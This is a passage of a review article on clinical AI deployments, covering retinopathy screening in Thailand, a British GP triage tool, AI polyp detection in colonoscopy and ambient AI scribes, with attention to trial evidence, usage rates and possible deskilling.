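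When the software did return a grade, nurses could identify a positive case at once and refer the patient sooner. One nurse had screened 1,000 patients alone, and Beede told MIT Technology Review that with this tool "she's unstoppable". Nurses had also hoped that the software would teach them to grade retinopathy themselves and support their readings when doctors dismissed them. "They don't believe us," one nurse said. When the software rejected a blurry photograph, it did neither, because even a nurse who had read the photograph correctly got no confirmation.

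The researchers responded by changing the rules so that eye specialists reviewed each rejected image with the patient's medical records before anyone made a referral. This spared some patients the trip but gave more work to the specialists, whose shortage had been the reason for trying the software.

### Why the software rejected so many photographs

Google had trained the model on high-quality scans and deliberately made the software refuse to grade photographs below a quality threshold, because a blur or dark patch can hide the features that decide the result. This makes sense as a safety measure, since a rejected photograph at least alerts the nurse to a problem. The Toronto kidney model, by contrast, kept making predictions from files in the wrong format.

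But a stricter threshold produces fewer wrong grades and more missing ones, and the usual accuracy figures reflect only the wrong grades. Suppose 1,000 people are screened, 100 of them have referable disease, and the software has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If it accepts every photograph, the clinic refers 90 of the sick people and 18 of the healthy ones. Now suppose it rejects the photographs of a fifth of the sick people and a fifth of the healthy ones, and the clinic refers all of these patients as a precaution. The clinic then refers 92 of the sick people and 194 of the healthy ones. The software's published sensitivity and specificity stay the same, while the number of needless referrals rises more than tenfold.

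Clinicians also disagree about which photographs are good enough. Beede points out that this judgment varies with a clinician's equipment and experience, and that an experienced clinician may know how to allow for bad lighting. It is therefore plausible that the nurses could read some of the rejected images, as they believed, but this is not proven, since many of them could not tell how severe a case was. Google's *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* later gave as one lesson of the project that the quality of training data, including how well it reflects real-world diversity, matters more than its volume.

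Michael Abramoff, an eye doctor who was then chief executive of IDx, which also makes retinal software, told MIT Technology Review that human doctors disagree all the time. He thought AI should fit into a process in which people discuss uncertain cases instead of simply rejecting them. IDx's own product also rejected many images. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) lists 35% of images as ungradable in an American programme that used it, and 29.4% in another that used a competitor, EyeArt. Neither programme dilated patients' pupils, and small pupils are a common cause of poor photographs. But in an American trial with young patients, the IDx software rejected nothing. Rejections therefore also happen outside poor clinics, and how often they happen depends heavily on the patients.

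### Accuracy on real patients

Two years after Beede's paper, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Tiwari and colleagues, 2022) reported accuracy results for 7,651 patients screened at nine primary care sites in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. Beede's team appears to have worked alongside this study, in which case the good accuracy and the nurses' frustration come from the same deployment.

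The software gave each site a result and a referral recommendation in real time. Regional retina specialists then read every image again as a safeguard, and a panel of three American specialists settled the correct diagnosis. For vision-threatening retinopathy, the results were:

| Measure | Software | Regional specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 91.4% | 84.8% |
| Specificity | 95.4% | 95.5% |
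| Positive predictive value | 79.2% | 75.6% |
| Share of negative results that were correct | 95.5% | 92.4% |

The software's higher sensitivity is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.024), and the specificities are practically equal. About four in five of its positive results were correct, but that share would be lower where the disease is rarer. The sites referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) for retinopathy, ungradable images or poor eyesight. The researchers excluded anyone whose eyes the staff could not photograph at all, which probably made the task a little easier. Google and Rajavithi Hospital in Bangkok paid for the study.

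In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the study, Yuan and Lee (2022) accept the accuracy results but question most of the benefits that might follow. They call advantages of AI such as better attendance at follow-up appointments and less grading for staff "implied but unproven". They note that the graders in the Thai programme are not retina specialists, so a routine service that used them as second readers might have lower specificity than the study found. More referrals would also not help patients who cannot get an appointment with a specialist. These objections seem right, and researchers could test the first.

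### What has happened since

*Transforming Non-Digital, Clinical Workflows to Detect and Track Vision-Threatening Diabetic Retinopathy* (Chotcomwongse, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of working that alternated from week to week at Uthai Hospital in Ayutthaya province in 2022. In AI weeks, Google's software graded each photograph immediately, a specialist checked it, and referred patients received a text message a few days before their appointment. In the other weeks, nurses graded the photographs first and passed abnormal ones to specialist staff.

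Of the patients referred in AI weeks, 89.1% kept their appointment. For the other weeks, Leigh and colleagues, whose review includes the study, give 77.3% in their text and 70.9% in a table. A gap of about 12 points could easily be due to chance (p = 0.158), but a gap of 18 points among 304 patients would be hard to explain that way. In either case, the text messages may account for much of the gap, and Leigh and colleagues rate the study at serious risk of bias for this reason.

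Photograph quality remained a problem at Uthai. Leigh and colleagues list 58.3% of the images as ungradable but don't say what total this is a percentage of. The hospital photographed patients without dilating their pupils from January to March, then began dilating them in April.

Better evidence on the value of a quick result comes from a randomised trial in Rwanda, summarised by Leigh and colleagues, that used different software. An AI determined which patients needed a referral. Of the 136 who got the result immediately, 51.5% attended their referral, compared with 39.6% of the 139 who got it three to five days later (p = 0.048). An immediate result therefore seems to help modestly, but patients lose that benefit when a photograph is rejected or an upload stalls.

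Plans for the Thai programme have become much larger. Rajavithi Hospital's *Expansion of Integrated AI Solution for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Thailand* is a registry entry for a study of 34,500 patients in 13 health districts. It lists a start date of October 2022 and an unknown status. In October 2024 Google announced that three partner companies would seek regulatory approval for the software in India and Thailand and aim for 6 million free screenings over ten years. Google Thailand's *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (2025) sets the Thai target at about 1 million. But researchers had published little on how such algorithms perform in clinical use, as Brant, Yin and colleagues (2025) noted in *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India*, which examined a sample of about 1% of photographs from Aravind Eye Hospital.

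### A triage tool in British general practice

A British deployment without photographs ran into some of the same difficulties. *Designing for situated AI-human decision making* (Wilson, Scott and colleagues, 2024) evaluates a tool that helps general practices sort patients' online requests. A patient fills in one of about 100 questionnaires, and rules based on clinical knowledge suggest which team should handle the request, how urgently, and whether by visit, video, phone or text. Another component compares the patient's own words with a list of worrying phrases and can make the suggestion more urgent. Staff see the suggestion without asking for it, and either approve it with one click or change it. The tool is an older kind of AI than the Thai software, which learned from labelled photographs.

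Some practices used the tool heavily, while others used it so little that the visiting evaluators struggled to find anything to observe. The developer had designed it for busy practices where a central team of doctors sorted the requests. Elsewhere, other clinical staff or administrators sorted them, and online requests were a small part of the workload. Some practices that received many requests closed the online portal early because they couldn't keep up. Development delays also moved the launch from spring 2023 to late autumn, so the evaluation fell in the busy winter months.

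Wilson and colleagues timed the staff before and after the launch, compared patterns of decisions and interviewed people. They found possible time savings at some practices. They found no evidence that accuracy had changed, but this result is weak because they had no independent record of the correct decisions. They also heard that some patients had to make more effort to get an appointment.

In the practices, the share of patients at each level of urgency shifted significantly before any AI suggestion could have played a part. To prepare for the tool, the developer had replaced eight time-based urgency labels, such as "24-hour" and "2-week", with "urgent", "soon" and "routine". Each old label corresponded to a new one, so the shares should have stayed about the same. Anyone making a simple before-and-after comparison would have credited the software with this shift, just as a quick reader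 of the Uthai results would credit the software with any effect of the text messages.

Both the Thai and British tools sometimes gave no answer. When a questionnaire contains too little clear information, the British tool makes no suggestion and staff sort the request unaided, which is much less burdensome than sending a Thai patient to another clinic. Patients in both countries did some of the extra work, and differences between sites mattered more than the developers had expected. The Thai problems may be easier to fix. A clinic can improve its lighting or start dilating pupils, as Uthai did, but a practice where administrators sort the requests would have to reorganise its staff or wait for the developer to redesign the tool.

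## Polyp detection during colonoscopy

Software that marks possible polyps during a colonoscopy is a continuous system, unlike the Thai eye software, which graded one photograph at a time. The doctor, called an endoscopist, passes a flexible tube with a camera through the patient's large bowel and inspects the lining mainly while withdrawing the tube. The purpose is to find and remove polyps, which are growths on the lining, before any turn into cancer. The most common precancerous type is the adenoma.

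Endoscopists missed an estimated 26% of adenomas in a pooled analysis of more than 15,000 tandem colonoscopies, in which patients have two examinations in a row (cited in Spadaccini, Menini and colleagues, 2025, *AI and Polyp Detection During Colonoscopy*).

The usual measure of an endoscopist's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma. Among 136 gastroenterologists who performed 314,872 colonoscopies, individual rates ranged from 7.4% to 52.5%. Each additional percentage point was associated with about a 3% lower risk of cancer appearing between examinations. The rate counts patients, not adenomas, so an endoscopist who finds one of a patient's three adenomas scores the same as one who finds all three. Because adenomas are more common in men and older people, a rate of 35% can be good in one clinic and poor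 in another.

### Markers on live video

*Artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy improves adenoma detection rates in routine colonoscopy practice* (Ham, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes one Korean system. A neural network selects parts of the image and estimates the probability that each contains a polyp. If the probability exceeds 0.5, a green box appears on the screen and an alarm sounds. The software repeats this as the video runs, so a box can appear briefly and vanish when the camera moves. A lower threshold would catch more polyps but also cause more false alarms.

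The endoscopist decides whether and how to act on a marker. According to the device descriptions in NICE's *Artificial intelligence software to help detect and characterise colorectal polyps* (2024), the Olympus system ENDO-AID directs attention to areas for further assessment, and Pentax's Discovery is not intended to make any diagnosis or treatment decision. The software cannot mark a polyp that the camera never shows, such as one behind a fold.

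A marker has to be easy to notice without hiding the tissue or distracting the endoscopist. *Designing Visual Markers for Continuous Artificial Intelligence Support* (van Berkel, Ahmad and colleagues, 2020) compared seven kinds of marker, drawn on video from real patients, in an online survey of 36 clinical staff. They preferred a wide blue circle around the polyp. The survey measured preference, and the preferred marker may not be the one that helps clinicians find the most polyps.

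The same group then ran a laboratory study with 21 endoscopists, *Initial Responses to False Positives in AI-supported Continuous Interactions* (van Berkel, Opie and colleagues, 2021). Each participant watched 14 ten-second clips from real colonoscopies, using a video-game joystick to play them forwards or backwards at up to 150% of normal speed. The researchers had placed a marker in every clip by hand. It surrounded a real polyp in six clips, and bubbles, mucus, a wrinkle or a small pouch in the bowel wall in the other eight. Participants pressed a button to indicate "polyp" or "not a polyp". The joystick gave them some of the control they would have in a live colonoscopy, but they could move only along the path the original doctor had taken.

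Participants slowed down within about half a second after a marker appeared, whether or not it was correct. They stayed slow for longer when there was a real polyp. They took an average of 19.4 seconds to answer correctly and 27.1 seconds to answer incorrectly. They gave the wrong answer in 14.1% of the clips that contained a polyp, even though the polyp was marked.

Participants did not find false markers much of a hindrance, and some welcomed a reason to look twice. But one nurse endoscopist said, "I would worry when disregarding an area the AI has flagged", and expected the extra checking to take a lot of time. More experienced participants found the markers less useful and more of a nuisance than less experienced ones did. These views might change after months of use.

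### What the randomised trials found

Most kinds of clinical AI have few randomised trials with real patients, but polyp detection has dozens. Spadaccini and colleagues summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Soleymanjahi and colleagues, which pooled 44 of these trials. The adenoma detection rate was 36.7% without AI and 44.7% with it, a risk ratio of 1.21 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 1.28). In tandem trials, the share of adenomas missed on the first examination was 35.3% without AI and 16.1% with it.

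*Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* (Shinozaki, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) pooled 48 trials with 38,986 patients and 16 different systems. No trial had tested two of the systems against each other, so the network meta-analysis compared them indirectly, through a control group that the trials had in common. The best-supported estimates were risk ratios of 1.26 for ENDO-AID, 1.18 for Fujifilm's CAD EYE and 1.15 for Medtronic's GI Genius. In 42 of the 48 trials, the detection rate was higher with the software than without it.

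A risk ratio gives a different benefit depending on how many adenomas endoscopists already find:

Gain in percentage points = rate without the software × (risk ratio − 1)

With the 2024 ratio of 1.21, a clinic with a detection rate of 25% would gain about 5 points, or one more patient with a detected adenoma for every 19 colonoscopies. A clinic with a rate of 50% would gain about 10 points, or one more patient for every 10 colonoscopies. This assumes the ratio is the same everywhere, which is doubtful because endoscopists who already find nearly all adenomas have little room to improve.

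Most of the extra adenomas found with the software are tiny and unlikely to become cancer. In the 2024 meta-analysis, endoscopists found 0.16 advanced adenomas (those at least 10 mm across or with certain worrying features under the microscope) per colonoscopy with the software and 0.15 without it. The trials measured detection and not cancer, so they cannot show whether removing more small adenomas saves lives. The 2026 commentary *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* suggests that large ongoing studies, such as the ACCEPT trial, may answer that question.

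Two randomised trials published in April 2026 found smaller gains than the average. In *Artificial intelligence assisted colorectal lesion detection in private practices* (Lux, Saßmannshausen and colleagues, 2026), ten endoscopists, each with more than ten years of experience, examined 914 patients in five German outpatient practices, nearly all of them for screening or follow-up. The detection rate was 34.5% with software the researchers had developed and 32.9% without it (p = 0.656).

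The confidence interval for the difference in the German trial runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 7.7. The average ratio of 1.21 would predict a gain of 6.9 points at this baseline, so the trial is compatible with both the usual benefit and no benefit. Lux and colleagues designed it to detect a difference of nine points. They now estimate that a trial would need more than 6,000 patients in each group to confirm an effect as small as the one they found.

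The Taiwanese trial took place at four hospitals whose detection rates in the national screening programme already averaged between 51% and 71%. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, report rates of 58.5% with the software and 53.3% without it among 1,356 patients. The software easily passed the first test, an undemanding one for "noninferiority", meaning a rate no more than ten points worse. The trial narrowly failed to show superiority, with a confidence interval for the difference from −0.1 to 10.5 points. Applying the average ratio to these hospitals would give a gain of about 11 points, just outside the interval, which supports the idea that the benefit shrinks when detection is already high.

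The software also had drawbacks in Taiwan. Endoscopists spent about 50 seconds longer withdrawing the tube, and finding more small adenomas put more patients on a shorter schedule for their next colonoscopy under American guidelines (10.4% against 7.2%). Professional advice differs on whether the benefit outweighs these drawbacks. Lux and colleagues cite a recommendation in the *British Medical Journal* against the software and a weak recommendation for it from the European endoscopy society. The American Gastroenterological Association recommends neither for nor against it.

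### Results from routine practice

All these trials took place during real care, so the relevant gap here is between trials, in which endoscopists follow a protocol and know that researchers are counting their adenomas, and routine practice. Ham and colleagues cite two meta-analyses of observational studies. One found no significant improvement in polyp detection. The other found detection rates of 36.3% with the software and 35.8% without it. This difference of 0.5 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.04) but much smaller than the eight-point gain in the randomised trials.

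Some hospitals did see large gains. At Ham and colleagues' hospital in Korea, two of the four endoscopy rooms had the software, and a nurse assigned patients to rooms as usual. The researchers matched 474 patients from each kind of room on age, sex, reason for the examination and other characteristics. The detection rate was 35.9% with the software and 26.4% without it. These endoscopists also knew that researchers were monitoring their performance, so conditions were not entirely routine.

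Claassen, Johnston and colleagues (2025) report in *A retrospective cohort study evaluating the impact of computer-aided detection* that two surgeons and a family doctor at a rural hospital in Washington State raised their combined detection rate from 30.1% to 35.8% after the software arrived. The data cover three and a half years, during which the doctors also gained experience. Nobody recorded how long they took to withdraw the tube before the software arrived, so they may have started to look for longer. The hospital received the equipment through a donation programme backed by the manufacturer.

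Pragmatic trials, which come closer to routine practice, have also had mixed results. Sara Singer and colleagues note that several, including their own, did not reproduce the earlier gains. But the British pragmatic trial COLO-DETECT, run at 12 centres, found detection rates of 57% with the software and 49% without it, according to Shinozaki and colleagues' data.

### Why the results differ

Endoscopists know whether the software is on, and may look harder when it is or less hard when it isn't. To address this, researchers in a Chinese trial with 1,010 patients gave the control group's endoscopists sham software trained to draw boxes around bubbles and wrinkles. Detection was still significantly higher with the real software. The comparison may overstate the real software's benefit, though, because the sham software produced almost only false markers, which slowed people down in the laboratory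 study.

A trial by Sinonquel and colleagues hid the software from the endoscopists. A second observer watched the markers during the examination and pointed out what the endoscopist had missed. According to Spadaccini and colleagues, this raised the detection rate by only 1.1 points, and the extra adenomas changed the date of the next colonoscopy in 2.3% of cases. If the software adds so little when endoscopists can't see it, a good part of the eight-point gain in other trials probably comes from changes in how endoscopists search. Such changes could still benefit patients if they persist after the trial ends.

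Another common explanation is lack of skill, on the theory that the software helps weak endoscopists most. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists in Norway before they had the software, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist found a polyp of at least 5 mm. This measure excludes the tiny polyps that account for most of the gain in other studies.

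| Study | Endoscopists | Detection without software | Detection with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hsu and colleagues, Taiwan | Fewer than 2,000 colonoscopies | 47.9% | 58.0% |
| Hsu and colleagues, Taiwan | At least 2,000 colonoscopies | 55.4% | 58.7% |
| Ham and colleagues, Korea | Trainees | 27.2% | 51.5% |
| Ham and colleagues, Korea | Experienced, with low detection rates | 19.3% | 20.0% |
| Ham and colleagues, Korea | Experienced, with high detection rates | 39.2% | 45.8% |
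| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway (polyps of at least 5 mm) | 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% |
| Pedersen and colleagues, Norway (polyps of at least 5 mm) | More than 1,000 colonoscopies | 28.3% | 26.7% |

Less experienced endoscopists gained most from the software in all three countries, but they did not always have the lowest detection rates. The Norwegian beginners found more polyps than their senior colleagues even before they had the software, and the experienced Korean endoscopists with the lowest rates gained almost nothing from it. Markers cannot help much if an endoscopist hurries or leaves parts of the bowel out of view. In the Korean data, an inspection of at least six minutes predicted finding an adenoma far more strongly than the software did.

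The gain among beginners is also less certain than the table suggests. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, Altal, Jadallah and colleagues (2026) pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found a risk ratio of 1.17, no larger than the ratio for endoscopists in general. The effect in a new setting is likely to fall between 0.95 and 1.46 (the prediction interval), a range that includes a small loss. In a Chinese trial of complete novices, the detection rate was 21% with and without the software.

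Endoscopists may also ignore correct markers, as the wrong answers in the laboratory study suggest. A trial that records only the polyps removed cannot show how often this happens. Unnecessary removals are easier to count. The review *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* (2026) reports that endoscopists with the software remove 39% more hyperplastic polyps, which are usually harmless. But Hsu and colleagues found no significant increase in the removal of harmless polyps. In Norway, some endoscopists found the alarm sound especially disturbing. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that experienced doctors may be less willing to use a tool intended to improve their performance.

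Endoscopists may also leave the software off in hospitals that have it. They have to activate GI Genius, for example. Suppose the software adds eight points whenever it is on. A hospital comparing all its colonoscopies before and after the purchase would see a gain of four points if endoscopists used it half the time. The gain would shrink to the half point in the observational studies only if they used it in one colonoscopy in 16. Irregular use may therefore explain part of the gap, but probably not most of it. It cannot explain the German result, because that trial assigned patients to the software individually.

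### Detection without AI after exposure to it

A Polish study suggests that the software might also change the comparison group, by making endoscopists worse when they work without it. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined four centres taking part in ACCEPT. The centres introduced ENDO-AID in late 2021, and from then on it switched on and off automatically, running on randomly scheduled days. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the introduction with those done without AI in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after the introduction, to give the endoscopists time to get used to the software.

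The detection rate fell from 28.4% in 795 colonoscopies to 22.4% in 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for the patients' age and sex made little difference. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had 27.6 years of experience on average.

Budzyń and colleagues suggest that people who get used to the software's support become less motivated and less focused without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists moved their eyes less when the software was on. If this explanation is right, the randomised trials overstate the benefit of AI, because the same endoscopists usually examine both groups. After the Polish centres introduced the software, their detection rate was 25.3% with it and 22.4% without it, both below the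 original 28.4%. But a trial run only in those months would have shown a gain of 2.9 points.

The lower rate with the software may also have another explanation. Poland suspended its national colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the centres used the free capacity to take more patients off their waiting lists. They performed 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second. If the added patients were less likely to have adenomas, they would have lowered both rates, but the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of the patients without AI. The researchers also had no data on withdrawal times, so they could not check whether endoscopists hurried when they had more patients.

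Regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones, is another possible explanation, since the largest falls occurred at the two centres that started with the highest rates. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI in London, warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible. Budzyń and colleagues list most of these weaknesses and, in a later reply to letters about the study, describe it as a way of generating hypotheses.

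In the Taiwanese trial, endoscopists worked both with and without the software for almost three years. Their detection rate without it was 52.9% in the first half of the trial and 53.7% in the second. This makes a gradual decline unlikely there, but the comparison would not show a sudden drop in the first weeks.

The Norwegian study is the most direct follow-up to the Polish one, and Yuichi Mori worked on both. It covered 5,013 colonoscopies, and in its final phase the 13 endoscopists no longer had the software. Between the phase before they had it and this final phase, detection rose from 31.9% to 36.3% among the less experienced endoscopists and fell from 28.3% to 27.2% among the experienced ones. Neither change was statistically significant after adjustment. Three of the six experienced endoscopists improved and three got worse. Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither a lasting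 loss of skill nor a lasting benefit from practising with the software.

Both studies could be right. The Polish endoscopists were still switching between days with and without AI, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it, so any loss may be temporary. But the Norwegian study had weaknesses too. The less experienced endoscopists had nearly two years of extra practice by the final phase, which could have hidden a loss, and some of them did fewer than 30 colonoscopies in that phase.

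Pedersen and colleagues also cite Okumura and colleagues, who found that detection without AI did not decline over three years. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls this a "reassuring signal", but gains from three years of practice could have hidden a loss there too. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* compared three endoscopists trained with AI and three trained without it, each over their first 1,000 colonoscopies without the software. The AI-trained group did better, but with three people in each group, differences in talent could easily explain that.

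Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter with the same title as the Polish study, accept its result but dispute its interpretation. They distinguish automation bias from "skill reallocation", in which clinicians practise a task less because a tool does it reliably, and focus on other tasks instead. An endoscopist with AI might spend less effort scanning the picture and more on bringing every fold into view. They consider this safe only if hospitals preserve clinicians' ability to work without the tool, and recommend regular sessions with the AI off and separate records of performance with and without it. Separate records seem worthwhile even if the Polish result has another cause, because an overall detection rate could hide a decline when the software is off.

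## AI scribes that listen to consultations

AI scribes are continuous systems, like polyp detectors, but they produce a draft of the visit note only after the conversation. The note records what the patient reported, what the clinician found and what should happen next.

Hospitals buy scribes because clinicians spend so long writing notes. Before they had scribes, clinicians at five American academic institutions spent more than two and a half hours on documentation for every eight hours of scheduled patient care (Rotenstein, Holmgren and colleagues, 2026, *Changes in Clinician Time Expenditure and Visit Quantity*). Researchers have linked long hours in the electronic health record (EHR) to burnout, a state of exhaustion and detachment from work.

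### From recording to signature

Olson, Meeker and colleagues (2025), in *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, describe how clinicians use a scribe called Abridge. Other products work in much the same way:

1. The clinician selects the visit in the EHR schedule, asks the patient for consent and starts recording, often on a phone.
2. Speech recognition turns the recording into a transcript.
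3. A language model turns the transcript into a note with standard headings. A common format has four parts: the patient's account, the findings, the assessment and the plan.
4. The clinician reads the draft and corrects it. In Abridge, highlighting a passage brings up the matching transcript or audio.
5. The clinician puts the corrected text into the EHR and signs it.

A scribe therefore saves time only if checking the draft takes less time than typing the note did.

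### Nine doctors in a Toronto laboratory

Murray, Ha and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, set up a room at a Toronto hospital as a family practice, with four cameras and a laptop. Members of the research team played the patients. Nine primary care doctors each saw four patients, two simple cases and two complex ones. They wrote their own notes for one simple and one complex case and used an AI scribe for the other two. The researchers then used the video to time what the doctors did.

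The headline result is a 69% reduction in documentation time. Murray and colleagues define documentation time as typing, handwriting and pasting the scribe's note into the record. The definition leaves out reading the draft, which is the main new task that a scribe creates. Their measurements allow other definitions:

| What counts | Without scribe (seconds) | With scribe (seconds) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
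| Typing, handwriting and pasting | 329 | 100 | −69% |
| The same, plus scrolling and waiting for the draft | 339 | 169 | −50% |
| Typing during the conversation, plus all the time after it | 349 | 209 | −40% |
| Only the time from the end of the conversation to the finished note | 155 | 209 | +35% |
| The whole encounter | 923 | 861 | −7% |

The 50% figure assumes that the doctors did one thing at a time. If some of them scrolled while they waited for the draft, the true reduction is a little larger. The 40% figure seems the fairest estimate of the reduction in total work on the note, because it includes reading.

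The increase after the conversation could be due to chance (p = 0.06), as could the small fall in the length of the whole encounter (p = 0.44). With nine doctors, the study could easily have missed a real change in either. But it found no evidence that scribes let doctors finish sooner once the patient stops talking. The saving came during the conversation, when doctors without a scribe typed for an average of 194 seconds and doctors with one did not type.

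Parts of the design favoured the scribe. Every doctor saw the patients in the same order, and each visit with a scribe followed one of the same complexity without a scribe, so the doctors had always had some practice before using it. The patients also differed, so differences between the cases may explain some of the gap. Doctors writing their own notes could not use the stored phrases and shortcuts that speed up typing in many clinics. But none of the scribes connected directly to the record system, and the copying and pasting may have taken extra time. Six of the nine doctors had used a scribe before.

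### The UCLA trial and the effect of low use

In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice*, Lukac, Turner and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians at UCLA, from 14 specialties, to one of two scribes (Microsoft's DAX Copilot or Nabla) or to a control group that worked as usual. The trial ran for two months from November 2024. Physicians with a scribe decided when to use it, whereas in the Toronto study the researchers decided.

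Physicians used DAX in 33.5% of their visits and Nabla in 29.5%. Compared with the control group, time spent writing notes fell by 9.5% among physicians with Nabla (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 17.2%) and by 1.7% among those with DAX (from a 9.4% fall to a 5.9% rise). The intervals overlap too much for the trial to show that Nabla is the better product.

According to UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time*, the average time per note fell from 4 minutes 30 seconds to 3 minutes 49 seconds in the Nabla group, and from 4 minutes 22 seconds to 4 minutes 4 seconds in the control group. So the Nabla group would probably have saved 18 of its 41 seconds per note without the scribe.

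The trial measured the effect of giving physicians a scribe, and they left it off in about 70% of visits. A simple formula separates this effect from the effect of using one:

Average change = usage rate × change in visits with the scribe

Dividing Nabla's 9.5% time saving by the 29.5% of visits in which physicians used it gives a saving of about 32% in those visits, with a confidence interval of 6% to 58%. The same calculation for DAX gives a saving of 5%, with an interval from a 28% saving to an 18% increase in time. Nabla saved 23 seconds more per note than the control group, which works out to 78 seconds for each note it drafted.

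The calculation assumes that the scribe changed nothing in visits without it. This would be wrong if, for example, physicians picked up a shorter style from the drafts and used it everywhere. It also assumes that the visits with the scribe would otherwise have needed about as much writing as the rest. If physicians used it mainly for long, complicated visits, those visits made up more than 29.5% of the writing, and the saving in them was below 32%.

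Predicting the effect of using the scribe in every visit requires a third assumption, that it would save as much in the visits where physicians left it off as in the visits where they used it. This is the least plausible of the three, since physicians probably skip the scribe where they expect little help from it.

If the Toronto savings of 40% to 69% applied to the 29.5% of visits in which Nabla was used, the average saving across all visits would be 12% to 20%. Nabla's result is compatible with the lower half of that range. DAX was used in 33.5% of visits, so the same calculation predicts a saving of 13% to 23%, but even the most favourable end of DAX's interval is below that range. Low use can therefore explain much of the difference between the laboratory and the clinic for Nabla, but not for DAX.

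Fewer than 10% of patients declined to be recorded, so patient refusal was not the main reason for the low use. It is unclear why physicians left the scribe off in the other visits, and the reason matters to any hospital hoping to get more out of the tool.

### The Wisconsin trial

Clinicians at the University of Wisconsin used their scribe far more, with a median usage rate of 71%, and only 22 patients refused. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Afshar and Baumann tested Abridge with 66 outpatient clinicians, 48 of them physicians and the rest nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive the scribe in three waves, so each clinician provided data both with and without it. *A Novel Playbook for Pragmatic Trial Operations* explains that giving it to everyone at once was impractical.

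Time in notes fell by about 22 minutes per eight-hour day. A few extreme values had distorted the measurements, but the reduction was still 20 minutes (95% confidence interval 15 to 26 minutes) after the researchers excluded the top 0.5%. The reduction in work outside normal hours was less robust. After they excluded the top 3% of values, it was about 11 minutes and no longer statistically significant.

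The trial's two main outcomes were survey scores. *Ambient Documentation Systems in Emergency Medicine*, a review that summarises the trial, reports that the scribe reduced a combined score for exhaustion and detachment by 0.44 points on a five-point scale (p < 0.001). Professional fulfilment rose by 0.14 points (p = 0.04), but this was not statistically significant because the researchers split the usual 5% risk of a false positive between the two outcomes, so each needed a p-value below 0.025.

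The entry rules may partly explain the high usage rate. Clinicians had to be willing to use the scribe, complete training, see at least 20 patients a week and own an Apple device. These rules suit a test of whether the tool helps clinicians who want it, but they make the result less useful for predicting what happens when a hospital gives it to all its clinicians.

The later rollout is somewhat reassuring on that point. Afshar and Baumann report that 556 clinicians now have the scribe and use it for 64% of suitable notes. The number of clinicians with a remote human scribe has fallen from 250 to 35, cutting costs by $4.4 million.

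### Who uses the scribe, and how often

Rotenstein and colleagues followed 8,581 clinicians between June 2023 and August 2025, of whom 1,809 received an AI scribe. At four of the five institutions, eligible clinicians chose whether to have one. The researchers counted everyone with access as an adopter, including people who hardly used the scribe, and compared them with colleagues without access using a difference-in-differences analysis.

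| Minutes saved per eight scheduled hours | Documentation | All EHR work | EHR work outside scheduled hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adopters | 16.0 | 13.4 | 3.1 (not significant) |
| Used the scribe in at least half of visits | 27.3 | 21.3 | 5.5 (not significant) |
| Used it less, or usage unknown | 9.8 | 9.1 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Adopters also saw about one more patient every two weeks.

The estimated saving of 16 minutes depends partly on the comparison with clinicians who had no scribe. Adopters' documentation time fell from 2.68 to 2.57 hours, or by about seven minutes. It rose among clinicians without a scribe from 2.55 to 2.66 hours, also by about seven minutes. The raw fall among adopters is an underestimate, because the "after" period began when the first clinician at each institution got the scribe, and many adopters were still waiting for theirs. But part of the estimated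 saving is an increase that adopters are assumed to have avoided. This assumption is reasonable because the two groups had followed similar trends beforehand.

Total EHR time fell by less than documentation time. Rotenstein and colleagues suggest that clinicians spent part of the saved time on other computer work, such as patients' messages and test results. Clinicians might also have spent some of it checking the record for accuracy.

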